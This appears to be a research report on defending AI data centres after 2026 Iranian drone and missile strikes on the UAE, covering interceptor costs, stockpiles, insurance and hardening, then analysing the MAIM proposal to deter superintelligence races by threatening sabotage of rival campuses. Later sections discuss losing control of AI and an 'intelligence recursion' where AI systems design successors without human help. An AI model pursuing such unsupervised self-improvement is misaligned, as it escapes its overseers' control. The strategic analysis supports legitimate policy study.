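Microsoft has already connected its Wisconsin and Atlanta campuses, more than 1,000 kilometres apart, with dedicated fibre to train models across both. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that a 10 GW training run across about two dozen American sites was feasible without a large increase in time or cost.

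Reliability is a bigger concern for a dispersed campus in a war. If all ten sites have to finish a training step before the next can begin, a fault at one holds up the other nine. Software can drop the missing site and restart from the last checkpoint with 90% of the chips, but engineers have to prepare for this. Someone also has to protect the fibre links between the sites, which a single campus would not need. Answering users' requests is simpler, because each site can work alone.

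### What the UAE's air defences stopped

Fainberg and Fadlon report in *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test* that the UAE received about half of Iran's strikes on the Gulf states, and that more than 80% of the weapons were drones. The UAE's Defence Ministry published running totals from the start of the war. Rasheed gives the early March figures in *UAE air defences destroy 6 ballistic missiles and 125 Iranian drones*, and Emarat Al Youm gives the May figures in *الدفاعات الجوية تتعامل مع 551 صاروخاً باليستياً و29 «جوالاً» و2265 طائرة مسيّرة* (2026).

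| Total up to | Ballistic missiles | Drones | Cruise missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | 181 of 196 destroyed; 13 fell into the sea and 2 on land | 1,001 of 1,072 intercepted; 71 fell in the UAE | 8 of 8 destroyed |
| 8 April ceasefire | 537 intercepted | 2,256 intercepted | 26 intercepted |
| 10 May | 551 "dealt with" | 2,265 "dealt with" | 29 "dealt with" |

Only the early March figures include the weapons that got through. By then the defences had stopped 93% of the drones, and 1% of the ballistic missiles had come down on land. Fainberg and Fadlon estimate that the defences stopped more than 95% of both over the whole period up to the ceasefire, but say that wartime censorship makes this hard to verify. If the 2,256 drones intercepted were 95% of the total, about 120 got through. At the early March rate, it would be about 160. Many of those may have landed in open desert or done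 little damage, but two of them hit two Amazon data centres.

*The Eroding Shield* (Cicurel, 2026) found that drones were harder to stop than missiles across the region and caused more than twice as many hits. Radars designed to watch high altitudes often miss low-flying drones. The Gulf states also have little time to react to ballistic missiles, which reach them in three to ten minutes but take 12 to 15 to reach Israel.

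The defences had American and Israeli help that a future campus could not count on. The United States sent extra batteries and 200 fighter aircraft before the war, and by the second week American and Israeli attacks on launchers had cut Iran's ballistic missile fire by more than 90%. Iranian fire continued on a smaller scale after May. In August, two ballistic missiles aimed at shipping fell into the sea, according to Pavithran's *UAE Defence Ministry*.

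### A $4 million missile for a $35,000 drone

Analysts often compare the price of an interceptor with the price of the weapon it destroys:

cost ratio = interceptors fired per drone × price of each ÷ price of the drone

Arab News' *What cost-effective options do Gulf states have to counter the drone menace?* puts the price of a Shahed-136 at $35,000, and other estimates are as low as about $20,000. The table uses the higher price and assumes one shot per drone. The figure for the Gepard, a German anti-aircraft gun from the 1970s, comes from War on the Rocks, and the figure for Ukrainian interceptor drones comes from Al Manassa.

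| Defence | Price per shot | Spent for each $1 of drone |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | About $4 million | $114 |
| Coyote, a small American interceptor | $125,000 | $3.60 |
| Gepard gun | A few thousand dollars | About $0.10 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $1,000 to $2,000 | $0.03 to $0.06 |

Fighter aircraft, not Patriots, shot down most of the drones over the UAE, using air-to-air missiles, according to PIR Center (2026), a Russian think tank. The UAE government called a Bloomberg comparison based on Patriot prices inaccurate. Early in the war, Semafor reported an estimate by Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, that the UAE spent $20 to $28 for every dollar Iran spent on drones. For a $35,000 drone, that is $700,000 to $980,000, far less than the price of a Patriot, so her estimate fits PIR Center's account.

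An interceptor missile can be worth firing even when it costs far more than the drone it stops. At Epoch AI's prices, a 100 MW building full of chips costs about $4.4 billion, so a $4 million missile is worth using if it lowers the chance of losing the building by as little as 0.1 percentage points. The difference in cost matters in a long war, because Iran can afford to keep sending drones that cost the UAE many times as much to stop as they cost Iran.

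Cheaper weapons and jamming therefore help most as the first layers of a defence. Suppose 100 drones attack a campus. Jammers throw 30 off course, interceptor drones stop 80% of the remaining 70, and Patriots shoot down the last 14. At one shot each, the interceptors cost about $56 million, compared with $400 million for a defence that used only Patriots. The cost ratio falls from 114 to 16, and the stock of Patriots lasts about seven times as long.

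These figures are illustrative. Guns and interceptor drones are cheap but protect only a small area, so each site of a dispersed campus would need its own. Jammers cost very little to use, but they are less effective against drones that can navigate without satellite signals, and a drone thrown off course can still do damage where it crashes. None of these defences can replace the interceptors that the UAE uses against ballistic missiles, which are Patriots and the more expensive THAAD interceptors, which cost about $15 million each.

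### When money cannot buy more interceptors

The UAE can afford expensive interceptors, but manufacturers cannot make them quickly. The United States used more than 1,000 Patriot interceptors in the war with Iran and received only 172 new ones in the 2026 fiscal year, according to figures from the think tank CSIS in Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026). At that rate it would need nearly six years to replace them. Lockheed Martin has agreed to raise yearly production of the newest type from 600 to 2,000, but CSIS expects American stocks to stay short until 2029. Reuters' *Factbox-What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026) reports that by August the war had also depleted Gulf arsenals, and some European countries were keeping missiles they might need themselves.

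Stopping one ballistic missile usually takes two or three interceptors, according to Hindustan Times' *Gulf States in Race Against Time to Repel Iran's Counterattack*. At two each, the UAE would have needed 1,074 interceptors for the 537 missiles it reported intercepting by the ceasefire. But Fabian Hoffmann, a missile expert at the University of Oslo, calculated that the country had ordered fewer than 1,000. The UAE must have had help from American batteries, received new deliveries, or fired fewer interceptors per missile than usual.

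Hoffmann predicted in the first days of the war that the Gulf states could keep up their rate of fire for another week at most. The UAE's defences held out until the ceasefire five weeks later, mainly because Iran was launching far fewer missiles by then. The American research organisation JINSA estimated that the UAE had used more than three-quarters of its newer Patriot interceptors, according to The New York Times' *Interceptors Save Lives, But Stockpiles Are Dwindling*. In early March the UAE denied that its stocks were depleted, according to The Irish Times' *How shrinking weapons stockpiles could affect the Iran conflict* (2026), which also reported that the country was looking for more interceptors and for laser weapons.

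For a campus owner, the number of interceptors in stock may matter more than their price, because an army that is running out has to choose what to protect. An attack on the UAE's desalination plants could leave people without drinking water, so it would be reasonable to protect those plants before a data centre, however expensive its chips were.

### Who decides what to defend

A company can pay for concrete, nets and spare generators, but it cannot decide alone when to launch interceptor missiles over a country. In the Gulf, national armed forces and the US military control the main air defences, and American officers work inside their partners' command centres. Cicurel describes batteries around major bases and ports, with the scarcer THAAD systems reserved for the most valuable areas.

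Central control also reduces the risk of accidents. On 1 March Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American fighter jets in crowded airspace. Such mistakes would be much more likely if every data-centre owner had its own missile battery.

Reuters' sources did not say who would operate the interceptors and jammers at the Emirati sites. The armed forces seem by far the most likely operators, and G42's link to the national security adviser should help it get their attention more easily than an ordinary company could. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the government's head of cyber security, said in November that data centres were now critical national infrastructure and that protection had to extend to their substations and cables, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). That status gives the state a reason to defend data centres, but it does not guarantee any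 particular site an air-defence battery when interceptors are scarce.

A missile battery is a lawful military target, so putting one inside the campus fence would give Iran a much stronger legal argument for attacking close to the data halls. A battery several kilometres away could protect the site with less of this risk, but short-range guns and interceptor drones have to be close to the site.

### Who pays if insurance does not

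Ordinary property insurance excludes war, usually whether or not it has been declared. An owner in the Gulf with only a standard policy would probably receive nothing for damage from an Iranian drone strike. The owner would usually receive nothing for lost income either, because that cover normally depends on the same policy covering the physical damage.

Specialist insurers sell separate cover for war and political violence. They limit how much they insure in one place because a single attack could otherwise ruin them. After an attack, they can charge more or refuse to renew. Stephen N R expects that further disruption to Gulf AI projects could raise insurance costs.

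At Epoch AI's prices, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would be worth $8.8 billion with its chips installed. If the owners could buy an assumed $1 billion of war cover, a total loss would leave $7.8 billion uninsured. Full cover for the first gigawatt would be expensive even if an insurer offered it. If a $44 billion site had a 2% chance each year of an attack that destroyed half of it, the average loss would be $440 million a year, and an insurer would charge more than that to cover its costs and risk. Dispersal could help because insurers are more willing to cover ten separate sites than to provide the same total cover for one.

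An uninsured loss falls first on whoever owns the damaged property. At Stargate UAE, G42 is building the halls and OpenAI and Oracle will operate them, so their contracts would determine who had to replace the chips and whether anyone still owed rent on a ruined building. Lenders would lose money if the owner could not repay them. Customers would bear the cost of the interruption if their contracts excused the operator, as Yandex's new user agreement does for drone strikes. The Emirati government might well pay for much of the damage, because the project is central to its economic plans.

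### Why the first phase stays above ground

Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate* shows that workers had put up the structures for the first 200 MW before the war began. By August they had enclosed both buildings and were installing equipment, with hundreds more pieces stored on site. The first chips had reached the country by May. To move this capacity underground, the owners would have to write off new buildings and leave chips idle during excavation. At the earlier estimate of $4 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt for each year of delay, delaying 200 MW would cost about $0.8 billion to $2.6 billion a year.

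The case is weaker for the other 800 MW of the first phase, since its owners could still change the design. But the site already has its permits, workforce and power supply, and it would be hard to get all of these quickly in the mountains. Most of the UAE is flat desert, and its mountains are in the north and northeast, closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is, so defenders there would have even less warning.

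Mountain halls make more sense for the sensitive government data that Reuters' sources mentioned, because it needs little space and must stay available during a war. Separate halls would also keep military work away from the commercial customers in Abu Dhabi and weaken any claim that the main campus was a lawful target.

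## The proposal to deter AI races by threatening data centres

Officials are redesigning the Emirati campus to survive an attack, but one of the best-known proposals for avoiding a war over AI depends on the most advanced campuses staying easy to attack. The proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state that saw a rival close to dominance in AI would sabotage the rival's project, and that governments should use this threat as a deterrent.

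### From a lead in AI to an attack on a campus

The argument is about superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. A state that had it alone could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might find a way to disarm a nuclear power. Its rivals could not rely on a promise not to do so. They would also be in danger if the state lost control of the AI, so they would want to stop the project either way.

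*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that governments would also have the means to stop a rival's bid for dominance. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies guard their secrets badly, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. If every government expects its rivals to exploit these weaknesses, none should think that its own bid would succeed.

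*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an escalation ladder that starts with covert sabotage, then moves to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on things unrelated to AI. The target has a chance to back down at each step. Hendrycks's main example of a project that would justify sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research and design their successors without human help.

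The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which each side could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, the sabotage comes before the rival has finished. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM therefore does not depend on retaliation, or even on the victim knowing who was responsible.

The plan also asks states to build AI data centres in rural areas, where a rival could attack them without killing civilians, as Jason Ross Arnold explains in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). This makes the threat more believable, since a government is more likely to carry out an attack that kills few people. But distance alone does not fully protect a city that shares a power grid with the campus. Parts of Vladimir lost electricity on the night Yandex's data centre there stopped.

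### Why its authors worry about hardening

A threat to sabotage a project deters only if the sabotage is likely to work. Suppose a government would gain G from reaching superintelligence first and lose L if a rival stopped the attempt. The threat deters it if the chance of being stopped is greater than:

G ÷ (G + L)

If the prize is worth nine times the loss, the government will hold back from racing only if it expects sabotage to succeed more than 90% of the time. A bunker that cut the chance of successful sabotage to 80% would make racing worthwhile. This calculation leaves out the risks of a wider war and of losing control of the AI, both of which strengthen deterrence, but it shows why a modest improvement in protection could matter a great deal.

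Under MAIM, states should therefore not harden their AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if a state did so anyway and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. A half-built bunker is also easier to attack than a finished one, so a government that expects to attack at some point has a reason to do so during construction. An early attack is not inevitable, however, since the United States did not bomb Fordow until about 19 years after construction began.

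In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr instead advises governments to hide, disperse, defend and harden AI infrastructure so that nobody can gain by attacking first. Mazarr points out that peace in the Cold War rested on weapons that could survive a first strike, and that MAIM reverses this logic. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also from RAND, likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

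A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the Cold War logic precise. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than:

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is a loss the attacker suffers either way. With I at 1 and D at 100, the prize must exceed 102 to justify an attack if the strike has an even chance of success, and 910 if the chance is one in ten. If the weapons are certain to survive, no prize is large enough.

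The paper argues that the race for advanced AI has no such safeguard, because a state that reached the goal first and kept control of its AI would dominate the others completely, leaving them no way to retaliate and no reason to wait. This weakens Mazarr's analogy, since a missile in a silo only has to survive, while an AI campus that survives keeps improving its models, which is what the rival fears. Most of the disagreement about hardening is about how suddenly AI will advance. Mazarr answers that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no single campus will decide who dominates.

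Better cybersecurity could also make MAIM more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, therefore lists a limit on cybersecurity among the policies that would suit a supporter of MAIM. AI companies would be hard to persuade, since weaker security would also let other people steal their models.

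### Can a state dig its way out?

For now, the record of underground building supports the assumption that a large campus cannot quickly be hidden underground. Lefdal, the most advanced commercial underground data centre, had 37 MW in operation in early 2026. Cheyenne Mountain took nearly five years to open. Digging a cavern for a gigawatt campus could produce millions of cubic metres of rubble, and the coolers would remain visible on the surface, so a rival would probably have years of warning.

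Burying a data centre would still weaken the threat. An attacker that could reach only the power and cooling equipment on the surface would cause a shorter delay, because that equipment is quicker to replace than scarce chips, and would have to attack repeatedly to prolong it.

Companies can protect a project more quickly by training one model across several ordinary campuses than by building underground. The three largest campuses have about a fifth of the IT power at the sites Epoch AI covers. If a project could use all the power at those sites equally well and had a year of work left, destroying the three largest campuses would delay it by three months. To delay it by six months, an attacker would have to destroy a third of the total power. Real projects have access to far fewer sites, so losing a key campus could delay them more, but their owners could also rent or build replacements.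 The case for MAIM is well supported in claiming that campuses are hard to bury, but less so in assuming that a project will stay in one place.

### What a rival can see

Satellites can show how large a campus is, but not whether its chips are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. Arnold identifies four difficulties:

- Chips, computing power and data centres are imperfect signs of progress, because a better algorithm can achieve more with the same hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in this way in January 2025.
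- A breakthrough might come too quickly for a rival to notice and respond.
- Many companies work on advanced AI, often at several sites each.
- Spying can itself cause a crisis, especially if the spies also steal the technology.

Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. China might buy chips for a national cloud service and provoke an American attack, or it might make a breakthrough that American spies missed. Even a good intelligence service would raise many false alarms if real emergencies were rare. For example, if there were a 5% chance in a given year that a rival was close to superintelligence, and the service raised the alarm in 90% of real cases and 10% of harmless ones, about two in three alarms would be false.

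In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say they expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to act. They add that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence and that MAIM at least encourages states to exchange information. That second reply is incomplete. *Superintelligence Strategy* says the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, but, as the MIRI essay points out, states need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The essay suggests that they could avoid this problem only by threatening unrelated targets, which would be much closer to ordinary blackmail.

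### Lines that a project can cross gradually

Deterrence is easier if everyone can tell when a state has committed the forbidden act. The MIRI essay, published as its author's own view, sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. It must be impossible to commit the forbidden act without crossing a red line. The deterring state must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly, and must have the ability and the will to respond. The punishment must outweigh the gain, and the other side must care about what it would gain and lose.

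The red line is the hardest part of MAIM, because AI takes over research gradually and a company can always say that its latest system is only slightly more independent than the last. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the early stages of self-reinforcing progress may already be visible in the work of AI coding agents. Yet Mazarr sees no sign that American or Chinese leaders think a moment of decisive advantage is near.

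Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no one has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. But the victim of a blackout knows it has happened, while a government watching a rival's AI project from abroad may be unsure whether the rival has crossed the line. Stating how it would respond cannot remove that doubt.

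### Copies and restarts

After sabotage, developers can restart training from the last good checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. The MIRI essay predicts that cyberattacks and missiles would slow AI projects without stopping them. It cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of those it could reach. In war games the essay's author took part in, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept making progress.

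Once training is finished, the owner can copy the model to any site with suitable chips, so destroying the campus where it was trained no longer gets rid of it. A rival that steals a copy may also no longer have a reason to attack. Delaney counts this as an argument against MAIM, since a state that expects to catch up quickly has little need to risk a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage does not have to be decisive, because it would force the racing state to spend money on protection and might persuade it to choose less dangerous methods. This may well be true, but it is a much weaker claim than that no state would dare to race. A government that believes its survival is at stake is unlikely to settle for delaying its rival's project by a few months.

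### A strike on a nuclear power

In an earlier essay, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The number of targets depends on the goal. Stopping one training run might require attacking only one campus, but preventing a restart could require attacking many.

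Even one missile would be extremely dangerous. Radar cannot show whether an approaching ballistic missile carries a nuclear warhead, and the country under attack would have only minutes to decide how to respond. Rendall and colleagues note that fear of a disarming first strike can make governments quick to shoot in a crisis, even when that fear is unjustified.

Delaney divides the case for MAIM into three claims and gives each a personal estimate of its probability:

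| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these figures gives about 25%. Protection affects the last figure most directly. If hardened and dispersed campuses halved it, the product would fall to about 13%. The claims also influence one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to fight back.

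Some critics doubt that the dispute would begin at all. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, observes that the two countries are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a few months into an overwhelming lead.

### Promises instead of threats

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways the United States could convince rivals that it would never use AI to threaten their survival. For example, it could make public commitments or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI models follow.

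Such promises have two weaknesses. A penalty that seems serious today might mean little to a country that AI had made overwhelmingly powerful, and future leaders might not share the intentions of those who made the promise. Patell and Guest think that restraint could still work, because rivals need only be reassured enough that war looks worse than waiting.

The United States could also try to deter sabotage of its own projects. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear strategy a significant gap and recommends committing to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state attacks American AI infrastructure. Sanctions might discourage a minor cyberattack but would probably not stop a government that expected superintelligence to destroy it.

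### Enforcing a treaty with airstrikes

Others want to use force to uphold an agreement. In a 2023 article in *TIME*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI development. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement broke the moratorium, the member countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The moratorium would also bind the enforcing states, so none of them could bomb a rival and then continue its own project.

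According to the MIRI essay, the proposal assumes that outsiders can detect dangerous progress early enough for an attack to prevent AI smarter than humans. The essay suggests drawing the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, because factories and campuses are much easier to watch than research. This would delay some of the benefits of AI. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues for a prohibition on the grounds that nobody has a technical way to control AI far more capable than people.

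A limit on hardware works best if dangerous training needs a very large campus. At Microsoft's power per rack, Lefdal's 37 MW could already run more than 200 AI racks inside a mountain. If better algorithms made that many racks enough to train a dangerous system, inspectors would have to watch mines and bunkers as well as gigawatt campuses.

International law is another obstacle. A treaty does not bind countries that have not joined it, and the United Nations Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The United States, China and Russia can each veto that approval. Lawful airstrikes against a small country might be possible, but the states most able to build superintelligence could block any resolution authorising force against them.

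### What recent attacks say about MAIM

The 2026 attacks on data centres were part of existing wars. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes Iran's strikes on Amazon as retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign. Russia said it was hitting military communications, and Ukraine was responding to Russian attacks. None of the three threatened to attack unless AI development stopped, so the strikes did not test whether such a threat would work.

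The Yandex strikes show that an attacker can put data centres out of service with cheap drones. Ukraine stopped all or part of three Yandex sites in four days. But most of Yandex's supercomputer hardware probably survived and the company moved it elsewhere, which is closer to the delay predicted in the MIRI essay than to the idea that destroying a building ends the project. These sites were also far smaller than a gigawatt campus and much easier to reach than sites in the American interior.

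Russia did not use its nuclear weapons when Ukraine, which has none, bombed its data centres. This is only slightly reassuring about a Chinese attack on a data centre in Texas, or an American attack on one in China, because Russia and Ukraine had already been fighting a full-scale war for more than four years and the Yandex strikes were a small addition to it. Under MAIM, an attack on a data centre could start a war.

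The Emirati response poses a bigger problem for the theory. After Iran's attacks, officials began planning to disperse and harden their campus, and Amoah and colleagues urged governments to spread out data centres within days of the first strikes. These plans have an obvious defensive purpose, and the more often ordinary wars reach data centres, the less a rival can infer about a country's ambitions from its efforts to protect them. Nets and walls against drones should cause little alarm in any case, because they would not stop a superpower's missiles.

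Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That is a closer precedent than the data-centre strikes, since the aim was to prevent a rival from gaining a dangerous technology, and cyber-sabotage came years before the bombing. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. The 2025 attack very probably put Fordow out of use, but within nine months the United States and Iran were at war again. In November 2026 international inspectors still had not returned to the bombed sites, so the attack had also made the programme harder to observe.
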